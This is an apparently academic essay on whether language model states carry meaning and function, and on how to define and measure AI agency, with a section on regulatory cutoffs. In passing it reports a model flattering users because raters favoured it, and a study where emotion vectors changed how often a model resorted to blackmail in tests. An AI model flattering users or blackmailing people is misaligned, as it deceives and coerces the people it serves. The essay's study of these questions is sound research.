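Even if training gives states functions, those functions might all concern text. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one islander so well that she doesn't notice it has replaced the other. But the octopus has never come across a coconut, so it seems unable to mean coconuts by the signal for "coconut".

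Models have internal patterns that match the world. For example, colour words produce states that are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. But such matches are easy to find. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses a proposal that large models come to resemble one another because they all approximate the same reality. Later researchers proved that accidental matches become more common as models grow, and when they corrected for this, many of the reported resemblances disappeared.

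Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a structural match between a model's internal states and the world gives those states meaning only if the model exploits the match, so that a better match makes the model more successful. Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in defining success as the kind of outcome that led the system to behave as it does.

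Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model trained before the move still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is a success if the model's task is to predict what people write, but a failure if its task is to name the capital. Williams thinks the task depends on how developers trained the model. Pre-training rewards probable words regardless of whether they make the sentence true. Tuning can penalise an answer because it is false, so the truth of a tuned model's answers helps to explain why it gives them. On this view, "Warsaw" is a success for a model with only pre-training but a mistake for a suitably tuned one.

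If this is right, content about the world could enter during training, and reach some states before others. Williams allows that pre-training might produce some of this content because it helps the model predict text. For instance, a model imitating a writer who is bad at geography might start from the real capital and then change it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, which it used to predict legal moves. They suggest, more tentatively than they do for tuning, that such a model acquires a function concerning the game as well as the text.

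A state that tracks an Othello board might therefore have content during pre-training, while one that tracks capital cities might acquire it only once feedback depends on the facts. Both states could acquire content gradually, as repeated corrections made the truth of the model's answers a larger part of why it gives them.

The feedback also has to depend on the facts. People who had not heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw", so one could say that tuning selects for what people believe. But if people mostly approve of answers because they have checked them, truth explains the approval. When they cannot check, how convincing an answer sounds may explain it better. The case for content should be strongest when a computer tests a program the model has written, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

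Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that tuning can matter so much, because it adjusts what a model says without greatly changing its internal representations, and because earlier GPT models could handle meaning in similar ways without it. But on a historical theory, a state can gain a function without changing, as Dennett's coin detector did when it was moved to Panama. Tuning could give a state a function by preserving it, just as selection preserves a useful trait by removing harmful mutations. However, if the feedback had no influence on a state, it is hard to see how it could have given that state a new function. Schüle's point may therefore apply to many states, which would have only the functions that pre-training gave them.

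### Whose purposes are they?

A natural objection is that all these standards belong to people. On this view, a false answer is a failure only because developers want true ones, just as a doorbell that rings when no one is there fails only by our standards.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this confuses how a state got its meaning with whether it has any. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them of it, yet their thoughts are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them. The states of models would get their meaning in the same way, from what people have said and written. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives a similar account, in which human talk about the world leaves traces in text and training turns these into stable numerical relations.

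Garson further replies that minds sometimes do the selecting, as when animals choose mates, but the resulting function depends on what happened, not on what anyone thinks now. A tuned model therefore differs from Dretske's question-answering computer, whose users could make "Saturn" mean Jupiter just by agreeing to. If tuning kept a state because it led to true answers about Saturn, a later agreement can't change that history.

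Training can also reward something other than what developers want. Suppose the people who compare answers tend to prefer flattery. A state that makes the model flatter its users would then do what training selected it for, even though the developers regard flattery as a fault. So the functions are not simply the developers' purposes. They would still exist because of human minds, so the content could be intrinsic without being original, like the belief that the surgeon wired into a patient's brain. Dennett would add that a history of serving someone else's ends does not distinguish the model from us.

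Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, presses a different objection. A model's states may be only *statistical encodings*, which compress regularities in the training data. Wu wants an explanation of a richer kind of representation, with three marks:

1. The state is directed at something in particular.
2. The system uses it in a way that depends on what it is about.
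3. It can be wrong by the system's own organisation, and not only in the eyes of an observer.

The third condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. An outside program calculates the loss, and wrong answers after training don't change the weights. But the larva that mistakes deep water for nightfall may not register any failure either. If this condition excludes the model, it probably excludes the larva too, and many teleosemanticists would take that as a reason to reject the condition.

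Wu also argues that existing theories cannot explain the first representations, because each at some point assumes a system that can already represent. The lantern game seems to be a counterexample, since its players start with urns and coin tosses and end up with a code. Wu could reply that one lantern is too simple to count, but would then have to explain why the same kind of process could not build something richer.

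### Changing a state to see what it does

Researchers can alter a model's internal states and observe the effects with a precision rarely possible in animals. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. They then averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a *vector* for each emotion, which is a direction in the space of possible activity.

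The vectors seem to track meaning as well as wording. When the researchers raised the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" from safe to dangerous, activity along the vectors changed.

Sofroniew and colleagues then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time. These ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71, while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.74.

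These correlations might have arisen only because attractive activities have cheerful descriptions. The researchers therefore added a vector to the model's activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities, and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the activities in the first half by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over some rival half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated most strongly with the model's preferences also tended to shift them most (r = 0.85).

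Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting record of a mood. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be a story character's.

An internal state could influence a model's output simply because it contains the prediction of the next word. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tries to rule this out for a model's "belief state", which is roughly the probability that the model's activity assigns to each hidden condition that could be producing the text. The belief state partly overlaps with the prediction of the next word, so the researchers also moved it in a direction that left that prediction unchanged. This still had a distinctive effect on the model's internal representations. The result helps to answer the worry that everything inside a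 model is about the next word, although a hidden source of text is very different from a physical object such as a coconut.

### Which theory would the experiments satisfy?

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts ideas of representation into three levels. At the weakest, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the next, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. At the strongest, the system must use the information. The correlation of 0.71 is enough to show that the state meets the weakest level, and the change of 212 points is evidence that it meets the strongest.

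A language model can build a representation without using it to predict. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the two with tests in which a model has to work out the layout of a network of points from observations and then perform a different task on it. Worked examples in the prompt get the model to use the representation, so finding the layout in the model's activity does not establish that the model relies on it.

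The weakest level does not allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual states carry as much information as anyone else's, so on this view the wearer has not misrepresented anything.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a higher standard that still includes no condition about history. A state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The emotion vectors plausibly meet all four conditions. Yetman deliberately requires robust behaviour rather than success, because someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map.

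For Williams, the emotion experiment would be incomplete because it asked the model what it preferred. Preferences have no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show that the vectors make the model more successful. Williams proposes a better test, in which researchers adjust a model's states to fit either the statistics of text or the facts of geography more closely, and see which change helps more. The two differ in the case of Australia, which often appears alongside "Sydney" in text although its capital is Canberra.

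Earlier experiments provide partial evidence. In 2023 Chen and colleagues pushed the states of two models away from the correct coordinates of a city, and the models became worse at naming its country. But Williams notes that both models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers should have measured whether the answers became less probable. They also did not compare the effect with the effect of changing how well the states fit word statistics. In 2024 Merullo and colleagues found that a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector. Adding the same vector to other countries often produced or favoured their capitals, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. This is good evidence that the model uses a relation between its states, but that relation could match either the map or the way people write about the places on it.

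A teleosemanticist would also want to know why the model has the emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vectors arose because tracking emotions helps to predict text, since a desperate character in a story acts differently from a calm one, and that tuning may then have adapted them to guide the model's own answers. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by checking copies of a model saved during training to see whether the vectors grew stronger when strengthening them reduced the loss.

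### One state, several verdicts

Suppose the "afraid" vector becomes active when a user reports a dangerous dose, and that this makes the model urge the user to get help. Suppose too that training strengthened the vector because such answers earned approval. The theories of function still disagree about it:

| Theory | Does the state have a function? | Is it a malfunction if the vector stays inactive at a dangerous dose? |
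|---|---|---|
| Selected effects, with copying | Perhaps a derived one, from the training program | Yes, if it has the derived function |
| Selected effects, without copying | Yes, if patterns of weights form a population | Yes, on the same condition |
| Causal role | Yes, in explaining how the model gives the warning | No, the vector just contributes nothing |
| Organisational | Not in the model alone, which does not maintain itself | Not unless the function belongs to a larger system |

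The causal-role theory's standard for having a function is as easy to meet in language models as in larvae. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors influence how often the model resorts to blackmail in tests. On the causal-role theory, a vector with this influence has a function relative to an explanation of the blackmail. On a selected-effect theory, it has that function only if training rewarded blackmail or something closely related.

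An organisational theorist could point to a larger loop, in which useful answers bring in money to pay for the servers that keep the model running. Williams, again following Shea, mentions that helping a system to persist is one of the processes that can set its standards of success. But this loop runs through a company, and an office coffee machine that keeps the staff working is part of a similar one. The vector would then have a function within the company, which would not show that the model has purposes of its own.

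These disagreements would remain even if researchers saved the model after each of a million updates and agreed on every weight in every copy. A causal-role theorist could date the function to around the time when altering the vector first changed the model's answers. A selected-effect theorist would date it later, once the vector's effect on the answers explained why the vector was there. An organisational theorist might find no function even in the last copy. Each date could be vague because training is gradual, but the dates differ because the theories define function differently.

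The theories would also conflict over a model whose weights had arisen by chance, much as they do over Swampman. According to Landau and Keren, Shea thinks Swampman would have no settled content until it began to learn from feedback, and the same should hold for the model.

The best reason to prefer one theory over another is that it helps people explain what they need to explain. A researcher who wants to know how the model produces a warning doesn't need to know the model's history. But a developer who finds the "afraid" vector inactive when the dose is lethal will want to say that something has gone wrong, and that judgment requires a standard from the model's training or from somebody's purposes.

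## Is there a point at which a machine becomes an agent?

A language model could have internal states with functions and meanings without being an agent. An *agent* is, roughly, a system that steers events towards a goal. In AI research, the word does not imply that the system is conscious.

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is too cold and turns it off when the room is warm enough. A chess program works out the consequences of possible moves, but only on a chessboard. An AI agent of late 2026, a language model connected to software tools, can work alone for hours when asked to fix a fault in a company's website. It reads the code, divides the job into parts, tries a repair, runs tests and changes its plan if the repair fails.

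People have long disagreed about where agency begins. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), some writers count even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say that a thermostat only behaves as if it were one.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock of the right size may block a pipe as well as a valve would, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it is not an agent.

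They illustrate the definition with a mouse on ice. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

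The mouse should go right. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two figures swap. If the mouse learns this and starts going left, it was going right in order to get cheese. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done equally well at first but would not adapt.

Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning, because only the training process adapts to what actions do.

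A chess program can pass this test for some changes. If its programmers told it that stalemate now counted as a win, a program that searches through possible moves would start aiming for stalemate. The AI agent can pass for many more changes. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works, but if it reads that the "delete" command now only archives files, it can take this into account without retraining.

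The definition gives a clear question, but the answer can still be unclear. A thermostat that spent an hour each week checking whether its "on" signal warms or cools the room would adapt to the new cooler within a week, but not to most other changes. How many changes a system must adapt to, and how quickly, seems to be a matter of degree.

### Agent or device?

A second approach compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a system as a *device* if they state how it responds to each input, and as an *agent* if they state a goal and assume that it mostly acts to achieve it. They start by treating the two as equally likely, then calculate:

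P(agent) = fit of agent descriptions / (fit of agent descriptions + fit of device descriptions)

The "fit" is the probability that descriptions of that type give to the observed behaviour, with simpler descriptions able to count for more. The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid of corridors with four coloured balloons as possible goals. Their results imply these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
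|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

These odds measure the strength of the evidence that a system is an agent, rather than its degree of agency. The triangle that took the long way round was worse at reaching its goal than the one that went straight there, but it had higher odds of being an agent because its longer journey provided more evidence. A probability of 50% means that the two descriptions work equally well, not that the system is half an agent.

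The thermostat is such a case. Suppose that "switch on below 20 degrees, otherwise switch off" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are equally simple, and that each allows for an error one time in ten. As long as the heater works normally, both predict the same clicks, so the probability of the second description stays at 50% however long we watch. If the second description were two bits shorter, it would have four times the weight of the first, and its probability would stay at 80%.

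The experiment with the cooler separates the two descriptions. Once the thermostat has had time to detect the change, it should stay off in a cold room if it is pursuing the goal, and switch on if it is following the rule. Each time it switches on, the odds in favour of the device description grow by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. After three such results they are 729 to 1, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is about 0.1%.

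The two approaches can agree if we watch a system under changed conditions, but they disagree about some systems that we have watched only under normal ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues treat this network as a good candidate for an agent, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is much simpler than a list of its weights. But the network's training is finished and it would play the same moves if the rules changed, so by itself it fails Kenton's test. Orseau's answer is more useful for predicting the network's next move in an ordinary game, while Kenton's is more useful for predicting what it will do in unfamiliar conditions, which is often what matters for safety.

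### Does the answer depend on a choice?

In another of Orseau's trials, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards another. If agents could change their goals, these movements gave odds of about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle was an agent. If each agent had to keep a single goal, the same movements gave odds of about a trillion to 1 that it was a device.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement of this kind depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices about what to count. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. For a thermostat, each condition requires a choice:

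1. The boundary could go around the thermostat alone or include the heater.
2. The source of the action could be the thermostat or the person who set it to 20 degrees, depending on which causes we include.
3. The goal needs some test of which goals are meaningful, because even a rock could have the "goal" of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
4. Switching on and off is adaptation if any change in output counts, but not if following one fixed rule counts as staying the same.

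Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from her speed relative to the track, but if she wants to know whether she can safely step onto the platform, she should use the track. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know what will happen after the heater is changed has good reason to draw the boundary around the thermostat alone. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles should guide the choice, and mention Dennett's suggestion that we treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful.

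*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle, since there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent. Even if so, some interpretations predict the system's behaviour far better than others, as the triangle running in circles shows.

Frame-dependence is also different from gradualism. Within each frame, every system might definitely be an agent or definitely not be one, even though the boundary between the two differs from frame to frame.

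### One scale or several?

Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin took a more thoroughly gradualist view, proposing a continuum of agency. In a passage from their essay *Cognition all the way down* (2020), quoted in Mind Matters (2020), they rejected the "simplistic essentialism" in which humans have real goals and everything else has only "as if" goals.

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, places systems on this continuum by asking how best to change what they do. To change what a clock does, we have to rebuild part of it. We can adjust a thermostat's setting without knowing how it controls the heating. We can train many animals with rewards without knowing how their brains store what they learn. We can often change what people do just by giving them a reason. Levin treats each system's position as a matter for experiment. Crediting a thermostat with hopes and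 dreams places it too high, because doing so does not help anyone predict or control it.

This is a practical way to compare very different systems, but it does not by itself prove Levin's claim that there is "no bright line". Responding to rewards requires an ability to learn, which an ordinary thermostat lacks. There may be a clear difference between no learning and a little, even if learning then improves by degrees. The AI agent also fits awkwardly on a single scale. Its developers can edit its weights, reward it in training or give it a reason in plain language, so it responds to the methods that suit clocks, dogs and people. *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis Ciure and Levin, 2025) suggests a more measurable quantity, the efficiency with which a living system searches for solutions to a problem. But that measure leaves out, for example, how much a system can do without permission.

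Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales, each running from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is how far a system can act without outside control. *Efficacy* is how much it can affect its surroundings, and counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. *Goal complexity* depends on how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and *generality* on how many kinds of task it can do. They scored four systems, including ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model that could use a computer:

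| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so neither is more of an agent overall. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not score a thermostat, but under their rules a system with even limited control over something physical scores 3 for efficacy. A thermostat would therefore score higher than AlphaGo on efficacy, although it would score very low on goal complexity and generality. Scores rise on some scales from thermostat to chess program to AI agent, but on others they fall and then rise again.

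Other writers would add to the list. The attributes that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) collects from 21 scholarly works include "temporal coherence", which relates to memory. The paper also reports that many writers follow a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A thermostat may run for years without supervision and still have almost no autonomy in this sense.

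Some boundaries remain even when agency is measured on several scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something with no goal, or no ability to affect its environment, is not an agent. A system can also move up a scale abruptly. They point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. If a company lets a chatbot run commands on its servers, the chatbot's efficacy rises at once, even though its weights are the same.

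### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Machines may become agents abruptly because the abilities they need appear abruptly, an idea that seemed plausible in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models.

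In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per token multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 20 are right |
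|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Steady progress from 0.80 to 0.95 therefore looks like a leap from almost nothing to more than a third. Small tests make the leap look even sharper. A model with a 1.2% chance of success on each question has a 55% chance of getting all the questions wrong on a 50-question test, so it may seem to lack an ability it has to a slight degree.

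This explains some jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two sets of exam questions began to improve only once a model's general prediction error fell below a certain level. The same thing happened when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice, which can change smoothly, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Partial credit can also hide a difference that matters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, which has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

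Schaeffer's arithmetic applies to AI agents too. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs. At 99.9%, it will finish 90%. Even without any new ability, a small gain in reliability could turn a system that needs constant supervision into one that people leave alone for hours. The change may be less steep in practice, because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

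More recent work has looked for jumps within training itself. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, varying the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, some models learned to handle longer numbers and others did not, and the two groups remained distinct even when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As models got larger, the share that succeeded rose mostly gradually. Someone who trained only one model of each size could easily see a sudden jump in ability, even though the underlying change was in the odds of success.

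There was also a real threshold. No models succeeded at the smallest sizes, and a successful group appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most models succeeded only at sizes well above this threshold.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when individual models acquire an ability, using saved copies of language models from ten training runs at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and the others learned at unpredictable times. All the models of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models learned earlier on average.

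The researchers traced these jumps to attention heads, which control which earlier tokens a model draws on. The relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly just before a jump and focused it on the few relevant tokens just after. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one, it gained most of the missing ability. This is good evidence about what causes the jump. However, most of the saved copies were 1,000 training steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous could have taken several hundred steps.

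Gradual changes may also lead up to a jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes networks that learn a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They soon memorise the training examples, but their accuracy on new ones stays low until it rises sharply much later. Measurements inside the networks show that the mechanism for solving the problem grows steadily while nothing seems to improve. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) likewise found that a model's attention shifts gradually towards the right pattern before its error suddenly drops.

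So some specific skills, such as continuing a repeated string, have dynamical thresholds. But an agent that works alone for hours needs many skills, and these experiments give no reason to think that a model acquires them all at once. A point in training at which planning, error correction and the pursuit of goals all improved together would be a much better candidate for the start of agency.

### Drawing a line anyway

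Laws often need a sharp threshold even where nothing changes abruptly. Alcohol impairs drivers gradually, but a police officer has to decide whether to arrest a driver. Most US states set the limit at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, while Utah sets it at 0.05%. Alcohol affects people in Utah the same way as elsewhere, but the state's legislators accepted more restrictions on fairly safe drivers in order to have fewer dangerous ones.

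The European Union's AI Act contains a similar cutoff. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, work to reduce them and report serious incidents. The cutoff is useful even though models do not suddenly become dangerous when they reach it, because developers can estimate the total in advance and regulators can apply the rule without first settling what a dangerous ability is.

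A cutoff is reasonable if it tracks what matters closely enough, if people can tell which side of it they are on, and if mistakes near the line do limited harm. It also helps if the cutoff is hard to evade. The alcohol limit does well on most of these criteria. The limit on training computation is easy to apply but tracks risk less closely, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. It is a particularly poor guide to agency, since the same model could answer questions in a chat window or run a company's servers.

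Both laws allow for this kind of error. They use an easily measured cutoff to decide most cases and a vaguer standard for those the cutoff misclassifies. A driver below the alcohol limit can still be guilty if the police show that drink affected their driving. Under the AI Act, a developer can argue that a model above the cutoff does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate one below it.

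Ethical decisions can need cutoffs for the same reason. A manager may think that an AI agent should have some independence because of its good record, and that independence comes in degrees. But the manager still has to decide whether the agent may delete a customer's files without asking.

The alternative is to make the treatment graded too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a system with little autonomy might need only periodic review, while a highly autonomous one might need constant monitoring and a human override. Graded duties make less depend on any one measurement. Under a single cutoff, a tiny difference between two systems can decide whether a developer has many duties or none, which gives developers a reason to stay just below the line. Separate scales also let regulators respond to different risks, such as by requiring stricter physical safety tests for a robot than for an equally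 capable chatbot.

Most graded schemes are a series of cutoffs. The engineering body SAE International divides automated driving into six levels. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4, the car needs no such help under the conditions it was designed for, so the person in the driving seat may fall asleep. A scheme can be smoother when it sets a quantity, such as an insurance premium or the amount an AI agent may spend without approval. A company could raise the spending limit a little after each month without a serious mistake, though it would still have to decide which mistakes were serious.
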